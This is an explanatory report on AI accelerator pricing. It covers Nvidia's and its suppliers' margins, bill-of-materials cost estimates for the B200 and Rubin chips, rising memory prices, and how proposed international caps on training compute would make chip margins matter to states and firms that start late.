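# AI chip makers' margins, competition and the price of training

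## How chip prices enter the cost of training

AI accelerators are chips built to multiply and add very large arrays of numbers in parallel, which is most of the arithmetic in machine learning. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same work. Developers use accelerators for training, which adjusts a model's internal parameters using large amounts of data, and then for inference, which runs the finished model for users.

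According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organization Epoch AI, Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 at its release in 2016, and its 2022 flagship, the H100, cost $34,000. A frontier AI project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips. Among leading AI companies with a known breakdown of costs, computing power takes up between 54% and 62% of the budget.

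Better engineering has made training cheaper even as chips have become more expensive. The H100 cost six times as much as its 2016 predecessor but performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Engineering explains only part of what a buyer pays, however. The rest depends on how much the price exceeds the cost of making the chip, and to explain that gap, we need to look at who makes the chip and who gets paid along the way.

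### From design to data center

Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD are vendors, which design and sell accelerators but don't own the factories that make them. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, a chip company that helps turn the design into a product and arranges its manufacture. TPUs are custom chips, accelerators that one large buyer designs or commissions mainly for its own data centers. Custom chips now ship in large numbers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia still led at the end of 2025, with about half of all accelerators sold by the five largest designers and more than 66% of the computing capacity in use.

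Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all of these designs, etching the processors onto silicon. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines for the finest etching. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the most expensive component of a modern accelerator, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC then joins processor and memory into a single module, a step called advanced packaging. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that no other company currently packages frontier accelerators at comparable scale or yield.

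The finished module usually goes through other companies before it reaches the end customer. Nvidia's direct customers include distributors and contract manufacturers that build servers, according to *Segment Information* in its annual filing. Many of those manufacturers are headquartered in Taiwan, and Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data center revenue from Taiwan-based customers in fiscal 2026 traced back to end customers in the United States and Europe. The end customer installs the servers in a data center and supplies networking, cooling and about 1,000 watts of electricity per chip. The end customer may be an AI company that trains its own models, or a cloud provider such as CoreWeave that rents the machines out. Rental prices are usually quoted per GPU-hour, which is the use of one accelerator for one hour.

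Every firm in this supply chain charges, or tries to charge, more than it spends. TSMC's profit is therefore part of Nvidia's cost, and Nvidia's profit is part of CoreWeave's cost. A developer who rents a GPU-hour from CoreWeave pays toward both of those profits, along with the underlying costs and any profit CoreWeave makes.

### Margin, markup and price

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold, before research and overheads. Markup is price divided by unit cost. The two measures carry the same information, and a little algebra connects them. Write P for the price, c for the unit cost and m for the gross margin. Then

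m = (P − c) / P = 1 − c / P

and so

P = c / (1 − m).

NVIDIA (2026) reported a gross margin of 75% for the quarter that ended in January 2026. At that margin, the price is the unit cost divided by 0.25, or four times the unit cost. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical chip that costs $10,000 to make.

| Gross margin | Markup | Price | Change from the price at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.0 | $50,000 | +25% |
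| 75% | 4.0 | $40,000 | none |
| 70% | 3.3 | $33,333 | −16.7% |
| 60% | 2.5 | $25,000 | −37.5% |
| 50% | 2.0 | $20,000 | −50% |

If a chip's production cost stays the same, a fall in the maker's margin from 75% to 60% cuts the price by more than a third, and a fall from 75% to 50% halves it. The same change in margin has a larger effect on price when the margin is high. A fall from 75% to 70% cuts the price by 16.7%, while a fall from 50% to 45% cuts it by only 9.1%.

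All of this assumes a constant unit cost, which includes other companies' margins. TSMC (2026) reported a gross margin of 67.7% for the second quarter of 2026. The margin fell to 66.4% in the third quarter as the company began volume production on a new manufacturing process, according to *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%*, a Chinese-language report by 张. Research and overheads took 7.8% of revenue that quarter, leaving TSMC an operating margin of 58.7%. SK Hynix's operating margin was higher, at 80% across all its memory products. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reported an operating profit of 83.33 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won for the same quarter.

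In a hypothetical example, a vendor spends $100 on an accelerator, of which $50 goes to SK Hynix, $30 to TSMC and $20 to everyone else, and sells it for $400. At the companies' overall operating margins, about $40 of the memory bill and $18 of the TSMC bill is profit, so about $58 of the vendor's $100 cost is profit for these two suppliers. If the memory maker's margin drops from 80% to 40% while its own expenses stay at $10, the memory bill falls from $50 to about $17 and the vendor's unit cost falls to $67. If the vendor keeps its gross margin at 75%, the accelerator then sells for $267, a third less than before. The vendor could instead keep the price at $400 and report a margin of 83%, so its margin alone is a poor guide to what buyers pay.

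### Why the price exceeds the cost

A high margin can have several causes, which respond differently to events. One is the need to recover expenses that gross margin leaves out. Designing an accelerator and writing its software costs a great deal before the first unit ships, and a vendor that sold at unit cost would never earn that money back. Some gap between price and unit cost would therefore exist no matter how competitive the market was.

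Market power is a seller's ability to keep its price above cost because buyers lack good alternatives. It lasts as long as the alternatives stay poor, even if demand falls. A scarcity premium is the part of a price that exists only because supply temporarily cannot meet demand. New factories or a drop in orders will remove it.

Memory in 2026 is one of the industry's clearest cases of scarcity. On SK Hynix's October earnings call, managers said that demand was more than double what the company could supply and that its capacity was effectively sold out through 2029, according to the Chinese-language report *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). Some customers were choosing shorter memory stacks to build more accelerators from the same limited supply. The company expects the shortage to last through 2030. Scarcity may not account for the whole price premium, since a market with three sellers also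 leaves room for market power. The premium would not necessarily disappear as soon as the shortage ended, because SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements, typically for five years and with negotiated price ranges, that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

Scarcity is harder to separate from market power in Nvidia's prices. A memory shortage limits how many accelerators anyone can build, which raises what buyers will pay for each one. How the memory maker and the vendor split that extra money depends on their bargaining positions. A gross margin of 75% is consistent with a seller that no rival can match, but also with one whose rivals are good but sold out. The distinction matters a great deal for forecasts because a large fall in demand should bring prices down quickly if buyers are paying mostly for scarcity, but may have little effect if they are paying for market power.

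### What a training cap would limit

An international agreement on AI could reduce demand for chips. Several proposals would impose a training cap, a limit on the computation that a developer may use to train one model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of the kind accelerators perform. FLOP counts the total work in a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s or FLOPS) measures the speed of a chip or cluster. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes FLOP caps, which restrict total operations, from hardware caps, which restrict the capacity of the machines. A pure FLOP cap does not limit how many accelerators a company may own.

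*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a draft treaty whose main provision is a ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By 2025, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the proposed limit, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The agreement would let people keep using those models.

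Other proposals set a higher limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) refers to 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre require a license from 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit training only above 10²⁷. The published caps differ by a factor of a thousand.

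The compute cost of a training run is its total FLOP divided by the operations one accelerator completes in an hour, multiplied by the price of a GPU-hour. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 280,000 GPU-hours, and puts the cost at around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost ten million dollars and a run of 10²⁷ a billion. A discount would matter to most states on a billion-dollar run, but to hardly any on a ten-million-dollar one. A government that insists on owning its hardware has to buy the whole cluster, however briefly the run occupies it.

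### Why a ceiling makes price matter to followers

A follower is a state or firm that begins large-scale training after the leaders and works up to the cap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a simple model of its position. Hardware price-performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how well a model performs for a given number of operations. When computation gets cheaper, more actors can afford any given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. But the leaders can also buy more computation with the same money, so they train better models and stay ahead.

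A legal cap on training operations would break that symmetry. Once a leader's run has reached the cap, cheaper chips cannot make it larger, while each fall in price lowers what a follower must spend to match it. Pilz and colleagues describe something similar for tasks with a natural performance ceiling, such as recognizing handwritten digits, where smaller actors catch up because the leaders cannot improve further. The parallel is imperfect because a legal cap leaves leaders free to keep better data and algorithms. They could also spend their savings on inference or on more runs below the cap.

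Better chips and algorithms also make training cheaper. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has roughly doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, so halving chip prices through lower margins would be worth about two and a half years of ordinary hardware progress. Algorithms have improved faster. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. MIRI's agreement would reduce both sources of savings by restricting research on more efficient chips and training. Chip makers' margins would then be one of the few parts of a follower's training costs that could still fall.

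The scarcity premium in chip prices might not fall under an agreement that limits AI training. The proposals by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues would also cap chip production, and cutting supply along with demand could leave the premium unchanged. Both proposals would largely permit inference, which also needs accelerators, so the training limits would affect only part of the demand for chips.

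We therefore need to know how much of an accelerator's price comes from cost, how much from scarcity and how much from market power. We also need to know whether an international cap on training would reduce demand enough, relative to supply, to lower that price for those who start late.

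## What company accounts show about margins

### Nvidia's margin since 2023

Nvidia has kept about three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit, which is what remains after direct costs, for most of the AI boom. Morningstar's *Nvidia earnings predictably outstanding results; strong forward guidance* gives a gross margin of 75% for the quarter that ended in October 2023, when revenue was $18.1 billion. For the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% on revenue of $115.8 billion, more than six times the 2023 figure.

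| Quarter ended | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating expenses, share of revenue | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 (adjusted) | $18.1bn | 75% | 11% | 64% |
| October 2024 | $35.1bn | 74.6% | 12.2% | 62.3% |
| October 2025 | $57.0bn | 73.4% | 10.2% | 63.2% |
| October 2026 | $115.8bn | 74.8% | 7.9% | 66.9% |

The last three rows follow GAAP, the standard US accounting rules. The 2023 row uses adjusted figures, which leave out some costs, mainly employees' stock pay, and so understate that year's expenses.

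The margin dipped in 2025, even excluding quarters in which Nvidia wrote down unsold inventory. It was 72.4% in the quarter to July 2025, according to NVIDIA. S&P Global (2026) links the lower margins of that period to the launch of Blackwell, the generation of chips that followed the H100's. By January 2026 the margin was back at 75.0%, and NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* lists 74.9% for April and 75.0% for July. At a constant unit cost, even the rise from 72.4% to 75% means a price increase of about 10%.

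Nvidia's margin held steady as its supply grew enormously, whereas a margin due only to a temporary shortage should have shrunk. But demand also grew, and the company still can't fill all its orders, so the steady margin could also reflect a continuing shortage.

### Who pays for expensive memory

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter that ends in January 2027, on revenue of about $130 billion, according to the company statement reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

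Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, had already blamed the drop on memory prices in August. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), she said they had risen more than the company expected and were still going up. She predicted that the margin would bottom out in the January quarter, then settle at 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028 (about February 2027 to January 2028) as price increases took effect. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* also attributes the lower forecast to memory and calls it the only blemish in the results.

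According to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), Kress said a year earlier that input costs were rising but that Nvidia was working to keep its margin in the mid-seventies. It kept its margin there for the next four quarters.

Nvidia's forecast for the January quarter implies that it will absorb the increase in memory prices at first. That quarter has an extra week, so weekly figures give a fairer comparison. At the midpoint of the forecast, weekly revenue rises by about 4% from the October quarter, to $9.3 billion, while weekly direct costs rise by about 18%, to $2.6 billion. Weekly gross profit stays close to $6.65 billion. Memory prices may not account for the whole rise in costs, because Nvidia is also shipping more of its newest system, Vera Rubin, which contains different parts.

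After January, customers will pay more. For example, an accelerator that sells for $100 and costs $25 to make has a gross margin of 75%. If more expensive memory raises the cost to $28.50 and the price stays the same, the margin drops to 71.5%, the middle of the January forecast. If Nvidia then raises the price by $3.50, it earns $75 per chip again, but because the price is higher, the margin recovers only to about 72.5%, the middle of the forecast for fiscal 2028. Nvidia's forecasts are therefore consistent with passing on the full increase in memory costs without adding any profit.

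A bigger price increase would leave Nvidia better off than before the shortage. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that some customers have received notice of AI server price increases above 15%, tied to memory costs. If the $100 accelerator went up to $115 and Nvidia earned a 72.5% margin, each chip would cost about $31.60 and earn about $83 in gross profit. Nvidia would then report a lower margin than it did in 2026 while earning $8 more per chip. But servers contain parts that Nvidia doesn't sell, so Nvidia's own prices may rise by less than 15%.

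### Rationing at a fixed price

Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the November call, reports that executives were confident in Nvidia's prices but did not rule out adjusting them as competition changed. They also said that Nvidia charges all customers on the same basis and gives priority for scarce chips to buyers whose data centers and financing are ready. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs led the company to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028.

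A seller that has to choose among willing buyers is probably charging less than they would pay. In August, NVIDIA said that customers' forecasts implied its business would double in fiscal 2028, but that supply would limit growth to about 70%. On those figures, supply would fall about 15% short of forecast demand. The true shortfall may be smaller, since buyers who fear a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need. In November, the company raised its growth forecast to 75%, partly because its suppliers had added capacity.

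Some of the scarcity premium goes to companies that already own the chips. According to Eastmoney, Kress said that rental prices for the B300, a Blackwell chip, had risen by more than 60% since its launch, and that some customers renewing multiyear rentals of the older Hopper chips were paying up to twice the original price. A cloud provider that bought its chips before the increases collects the higher rent while its purchase cost stays the same. Nvidia's gross margin barely moved during 2026, so a developer who rents can face a steep rise in training costs that isn't reflected in that margin.

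Nvidia has begun to claim part of that rent. Under an arrangement Kress described in August, it guarantees a cloud provider a minimum income on part of a data center and takes a share of the revenue above that minimum. She said this could bring in billions of dollars over the medium to long term. Nvidia would then earn some of its money from a chip after selling it, so the purchase price alone would understate the total.

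### Does the margin pay for research?

Research took up a small part of Nvidia's gross margin in the October quarter, although high chip prices are commonly defended as necessary to pay for it. Operating expenses were $9.2 billion, or 7.9% of revenue, and research cost less than that because the total also includes sales and administration. Operating income, the profit left after all of these costs, was $77.5 billion.

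Direct costs were about $29.2 billion, and operating expenses brought the total to $38.4 billion. Nvidia could have covered that total by selling the same products at a third of their actual prices, with a gross margin of 24%. A company needs some profit, so a gross margin of 50% is a more realistic test. At that margin, prices would have been about half their actual level and revenue would have been $58.4 billion. Nvidia would still have had an operating income of $20 billion, or 34% of revenue, without cutting its research.

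Research costs also grow more slowly than sales. Once Nvidia has designed a chip and written the software for it, selling another million requires little extra research. Between the October quarters of 2024 and 2026, operating expenses roughly doubled while revenue more than tripled. In the latest quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases, about three times its operating expenses.

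Defenders of these margins can reply that one quarter's expenses are the wrong comparison, because the chips on sale in 2026 depend on years of earlier work. That work includes CUDA, the software programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's hardware. Revenue from successful products also has to cover the cost of failed designs, and investors expect a return for taking the risk.

The reply is reasonable, but Nvidia's accounts already include some of the cost of failure. US accounting rules generally require a company to count research as an expense when it does the work, whether or not the project succeeds, so the $9.2 billion of operating expenses includes the cost of current projects that will fail. Earlier spending was also lower, with quarterly operating expenses of $4.3 billion two years before. On the generous assumption that every dollar of today's expenses has to bring back four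 dollars to make up for delay and failure, those expenses would account for $36.8 billion of the quarter's $86.6 billion gross profit. The other $49.8 billion, or 43% of revenue, would remain unexplained. Each dollar would have to bring back more than nine to account for all the gross profit.

A return that large isn't absurd for an investor who backed the company before anyone knew it would win. Someone who gives a venture one chance in ten needs a tenfold return if it succeeds to break even on average. Nvidia's accounts show what the winner spent but not what investors lost on other chip companies, so we can't work out the odds from them. This argument is about fair reward for past risk, however. A lower price in 2027 would not undo research Nvidia has already done, but it could discourage the next round of investment, by Nvidia or by a challenger hoping to earn similar profits.

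Nvidia also takes a newer kind of risk by promising to buy parts long before it has sold the chips that will contain them. Its purchase commitments had reached $390 billion by October 2026, according to Eastmoney. In August, Kress said the largest part fell within the first three years. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Morningstar estimated in August that Nvidia's revenue would approach $700 billion in fiscal 2028. At a gross margin of 72.5%, direct costs that year would be about $190 billion, so the commitments equal roughly two years of direct costs at that level.

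If demand collapsed and 25% of those purchases became worthless, Nvidia would lose about $98 billion, more than its operating income in any quarter so far. The company has also guaranteed payments on behalf of some customers, and Shilov puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. A prudent company would want some extra margin to cover a risk of this size. But the commitments also secure memory and packaging capacity that rivals need, so they may protect Nvidia's position.

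### The rest of the supply chain

SK Hynix kept a larger share of its revenue as operating profit than Nvidia did in the autumn of 2026.

| Company | Quarter ended | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | September 2026 | – | 80% |
| Nvidia | October 2026 | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| TSMC | September 2026 | 66.4% | 58.7% |

Memory and manufacturing need far more capital than chip design because TSMC and SK Hynix have to build and equip factories and Nvidia doesn't. TSMC therefore needs a larger investment to earn each dollar of profit than Nvidia does, so equal margins would not mean equal returns on investment. SK Hynix's 80% margin is still remarkable because it is calculated after deducting depreciation on its factories and equipment.

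Other vendors have lower margins than Nvidia. In the autumn of 2025, when Nvidia's gross margin was 73.4%, AMD reported 52%. AMD also sells processors for personal computers and game consoles, so its data center business is the closer match. That business had an operating margin of about 25%, compared with 63% for Nvidia as a whole, although AMD's figure includes server processors as well as accelerators. Broadcom had a gross margin of about 68%, but that includes a large software business. Micron reported a gross margin of 56% for the quarter ending in November 2025, before the price rises of 2026.

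AMD's accounts help separate scarcity from market power because AMD depends on the same manufacturer and three memory suppliers as Nvidia. A shortage of parts limits both companies, so it can't by itself explain why Nvidia earns so much more on each dollar of sales. Nvidia must have some advantage of its own, such as faster chips, better software, networking equipment that rivals can't match or customers who find it hard to leave. Its size also raises its operating margin, because it spreads its research spending over far more sales, but that doesn't explain why the two companies' gross margins were 21 points apart.

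When memory prices rise, the memory makers gain first. Nvidia loses a few points of margin until its own price increases take effect, and a vendor with a thinner margin is less able to absorb the extra cost in the meantime. Suppose Nvidia and a rival each spend $25 on a chip, which Nvidia sells for $100 and the rival for $50. An extra $3.50 of memory cost takes less than 5% of Nvidia's gross profit and 14% of the rival's, so the rival is hurt more if both hold their prices. If both pass on the increase, the rival's price rises by 7% and Nvidia's by 3.5%, which narrows the rival's price advantage in percentage terms.

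### What the accounts leave out

Nvidia publishes one gross margin for the whole company, which combines accelerators with networking equipment, central processors and graphics cards for games. Data center sales made up $107.6 billion of the $115.8 billion in revenue, so the margin on those sales can't be far from the company average. It lies between 72.9%, which assumes the other products cost nothing to make, and 80.5%, which assumes they earned nothing above their direct cost. S&P Global gives a data center margin of 78% for fiscal 2024 and 2025 and an analysts' consensus of 74% for fiscal 2026.

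Margins differ by product within the data center business, and Nvidia only occasionally hints at them. Kress said in August that shipments of an older Hopper chip to China were lowering the company's average margin, though they made up less than 1% of data center revenue.

Chips and whole systems are harder to separate in the accounts. Nvidia increasingly sells complete racks, which contain cables, cooling parts and other components that it may resell at a modest profit. If a fifth of its revenue came from such items at a gross margin of 30%, the remaining products would need a margin of 86% to produce the reported average. They would then sell for about seven times their cost, rather than the four times implied by the average. Outsiders can't tell from the accounts how close this example is to the truth.

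Bigger systems also make it hard to tell whether Nvidia has raised its prices. Nvidia estimates that it earned about $18 billion for each gigawatt of data center capacity with the Hopper generation, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Performance rose with each generation, and the latest figure includes processors and networking equipment that customers might once have bought elsewhere. On the August call, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, put the full cost of a gigawatt at about $30 billion five years earlier and $60 billion in 2026. By these rough numbers, Nvidia's share of the cost has grown from 60% to about 67%. The increase may reflect a higher price for the same computation, payment for extra equipment, or both, and revenue per gigawatt doesn't separate the two.

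Company accounts do not show how much of Nvidia's profit comes from market power and how much from scarcity. The comparison with AMD suggests that market power, or at least a better product, accounts for a good part of the margin. The rationing of chips and the rise in rental prices show that chips are scarce, but also that Nvidia has not raised its prices as far as scarcity would allow. A direct test would need a period in which supply exceeded demand. Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck at least through the end of fiscal 2028, so its results are unlikely to provide such a test before 2028 unless demand falls first.

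## Estimates of what an accelerator costs to make

Nvidia reports one gross margin for everything it sells. To estimate the margin on a single chip, outside analysts add up the cost of its parts in what the industry calls a bill of materials. Epoch AI did this for the B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and published its inputs. Its estimate covers the finished module but not the server or rack around it.

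### Adding up the parts of a B200

A B200 has two processor dies of about 800 square millimeters each. TSMC makes them on silicon wafers 300 millimeters across, which Epoch AI estimates cost $17,000 each. About 62 dies of this size fit on a wafer. Epoch AI considers a yield (the share of dies that work) of 60% most likely, with a range of 40% to 70%. At 60%, a wafer gives about 37 good dies at roughly $460 each, so the two in a B200 cost a little over $900.

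The chip's memory costs about $2,900. It has 192 gigabytes of HBM3E, the generation before the current HBM4, at $14 to $17 per gigabyte.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia pays about $1,100 to package a B200. TSMC doesn't publish what it charges to package one chip, so Epoch AI starts from TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging. It attributes 70–85% of this to CoWoS, the type that Nvidia's chips need. Nvidia uses 63–70% of CoWoS capacity, and Epoch AI assumes that it pays between 1 and 1.3 times its proportional share because its packages are large and complicated. Epoch AI then divides the total among 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips, assigning a higher cost to the version with more memory.

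Some packages fail their tests, which makes the dies and memory inside them worthless. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% succeed. At 79%, Nvidia has to buy 1.27 sets of dies and memory for every working chip, which adds about $1,000 to their $3,800 cost. The packaging charge needs no correction because Epoch AI already divided TSMC's revenue by the number of good packages.

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives the total production cost and its main components. The last row of the table covers the remainder: power delivery parts, the circuit board, and final assembly and testing.

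| Part of the B200 | Estimated cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in packaging | $1,000 | 16% |
| Processor dies | $900 | 14% |
| Other parts | $500 | 8% |
| Total | $6,400 | 100% |

Three-quarters of the packaging loss is also memory. With the wasted stacks included, memory makes up about 57% of the cost.

Epoch AI combines the uncertain inputs in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each input from its plausible range and adds up the cost. Most results fall between $5,700 and $7,300. The chip would cost about $8,700 if die yield, memory price and packaging yield all took their worst values, and about $5,250 if all three took their best. The simulation's range is narrower because these extremes rarely occur together.

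### How far to trust the estimate

Nvidia's accounts provide one check on Epoch AI's cost estimates. When the United States restricted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China, the company wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 stock. Companies value stock at what it cost to make, so Epoch AI divided the write-down by its own estimate of the H20's cost. It got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as independent reports of how many were left unsold. These figures imply a cost of roughly $2,700 to $3,200 per H20. This is encouraging, but the H20 is an older design with more mature packaging, so the match doesn't test Epoch AI's estimate of the B200's packaging loss, which ranges from $420 to $1,700.

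The memory price is more doubtful. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a report that SK Hynix charged in the mid-$300s for a twelve-layer, 36-gigabyte stack of HBM3E. That works out to about $10 per gigabyte, well below the lowest value in the simulation. At that price, a B200 would cost about $5,200 to make, which is also below Epoch AI's range.

Total spending on HBM, however, suggests that the average price may be closer to $15 than to the reported SK Hynix contract price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon bought $31.5 billion of HBM in 2025, about 90% of a world market that Micron put at $35 billion. If they had paid a third less, they would have spent $21 billion, and other buyers would have had to spend the remaining $14 billion. That seems unlikely in a year when US export controls largely shut out Chinese customers. Whichever price is closer, the true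 uncertainty about the B200's cost is wider than the simulation's range.

### From the chip's margin to the company's

Epoch AI cites reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200. At a cost of $6,400, the gross margin is

1 − 6,400 / 30,000 = 79%

at the lower price and 84% at the higher one. The buyer pays between 4.7 and 6.3 times the production cost. Errors in the cost estimate hardly change this picture. A chip that cost $7,300 and sold for $30,000 would still have a margin of 76%.

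Nvidia's company-wide gross margin was about 73% when Epoch AI made its estimate. The margin on the chip alone is higher, and most of the difference probably comes from Nvidia selling its chips inside boards and racks with many other components. Suppose a B200 costs $6,400 to make and sells for $35,000, a margin of 82%. If Nvidia adds boards, cables and cooling parts that cost $5,000 and charges $6,000 for them, the package costs $11,400 and sells for $41,000. Its margin is 72%, although the chip is just as profitable. Nvidia's direct costs also include warranties, shipping and write-downs of unsold stock, none of which appears in a bill of materials. Epoch AI leaves out research and software too, but so does the company-wide gross margin, so they can't explain the difference.

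The markup may have been even larger in the previous generation. *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* (Patel, Xie and Tseng, 2024) puts the H100's gross margin above 85%, which implies a cost below $5,100 at the chip's price of $34,000. Epoch AI's estimate of $3,480 for the H200, a later version with more memory, is consistent with that. The B200 costs almost twice as much to make as the H200 and sells for about what the H100 did. Nvidia's gross margin therefore seems to be smaller on Blackwell chips, though its company-wide margin stayed near three-quarters.

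### Memory's growing share

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The figures cover the same four designers and count wasted memory as memory. Packaging fell from 19% to 15% and other parts from 15% to about 10%, while processor dies stayed at 13–14%. If only the cost of memory is treated as uncertain, memory's share was 48–56% in the first quarter of 2024 and 60–67% in the last quarter of 2025, so the increase is clear. The two ranges would overlap slightly if every component's cost were at the least favorable end of its range.

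The increase was mainly due to each chip carrying more memory. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, the H200 has 141, the B200 has 192 and the B300 has 288. Total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and about $20 billion of the extra $30 billion went to memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

Any scarcity premium in the cost of components is most likely to be in the price of memory. In the same data, the four designers' share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. They used 98–99% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, but their share fell to around 85% after TSMC expanded. They used only about a tenth of the most advanced processor wafers and can outbid phone makers for more, whereas making more HBM requires new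 factory capacity.

### If memory prices double

We can write the B200's cost as

C = (L + M) / y + K + A,

where L is the cost of the processor dies, M the cost of the memory, y the share of packages that work, K the packaging charge and A the other parts. With y at 79%, each extra dollar spent on memory raises the chip's cost by $1.27, because Nvidia also pays for the memory it loses. Doubling M from $2,900 to $5,800 raises the total from $6,400 to about $10,100, an increase of 58%. Doubling the price of processor wafers would add only about $1,100.

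| Memory price per gigabyte | Cost of a B200 | Margin at $30,000 | Margin at $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5,200 | 83% | 87% |
| $15 (Epoch AI's estimate) | $6,400 | 79% | 84% |
| $30 (doubled) | $10,100 | 66% | 75% |

To keep the same dollar margin per chip after the doubling, Nvidia would have to charge $3,700 more, an increase of 9–12%. To keep its percentage margin at 79%, it would have to raise a $30,000 price to about $47,000. That is about $13,300 more than the buyer would pay under the first policy, which exceeds the cost of the memory.

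A doubling of HBM prices is close to what forecasters expect. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports a forecast that the average price will rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027, or from about $13 to $30 per gigabyte. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) cites lower forecasts, from analysts who expected contract prices to rise by more than 50% and from the bank UBS, which predicted 79%. Part of the increase in the average comes from a shift to HBM4, which costs more, so the older memory in a B200 may not double in price.

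Chip designers can also use less memory. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia is considering memory stacks with eight layers instead of twelve for Rubin Ultra, a future chip. An eight-layer stack holds a third less, but *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports that it costs 10–20% more per gigabyte because every stack needs the same base layer. An eight-layer stack would therefore cost 20–27% less than a twelve-layer one. The chip would cost less than the formula predicts, but it would also have less memory, so the price per chip would understate how much more expensive computing had become.

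### Rubin, MI400 and TPUs

Public estimates for newer chips are rougher. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system uses a "Superchip" that combines two Rubin GPUs with one Vera central processor (CPU). Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* estimates the cost of a Superchip at $38,902, of which $24,297, or 62%, is memory. The CPU's ordinary memory accounts for $19,355 of the memory cost, while the HBM4 costs $4,943 per GPU. DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin成本拆解曝光 記憶體佔62%、SOCAMM2成本更勝HBM4* (2026) reports the same 62%.

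These figures don't quite add up, because the memory total equals the CPU's memory plus the HBM4 of only one of the Superchip's two GPUs. Including the second GPU's HBM4 would raise the total to about $43,800 and the memory share to 67%. Estimates of the cost of the CPU's memory also differ widely. The brokerage GF Securities originally put it at $1.2 million for a rack of 36 Superchips, or about $33,000 each, according to TrendForce. Halving the amount of memory, which Nvidia may do because of the shortage, would cut that to $586,000 per rack.

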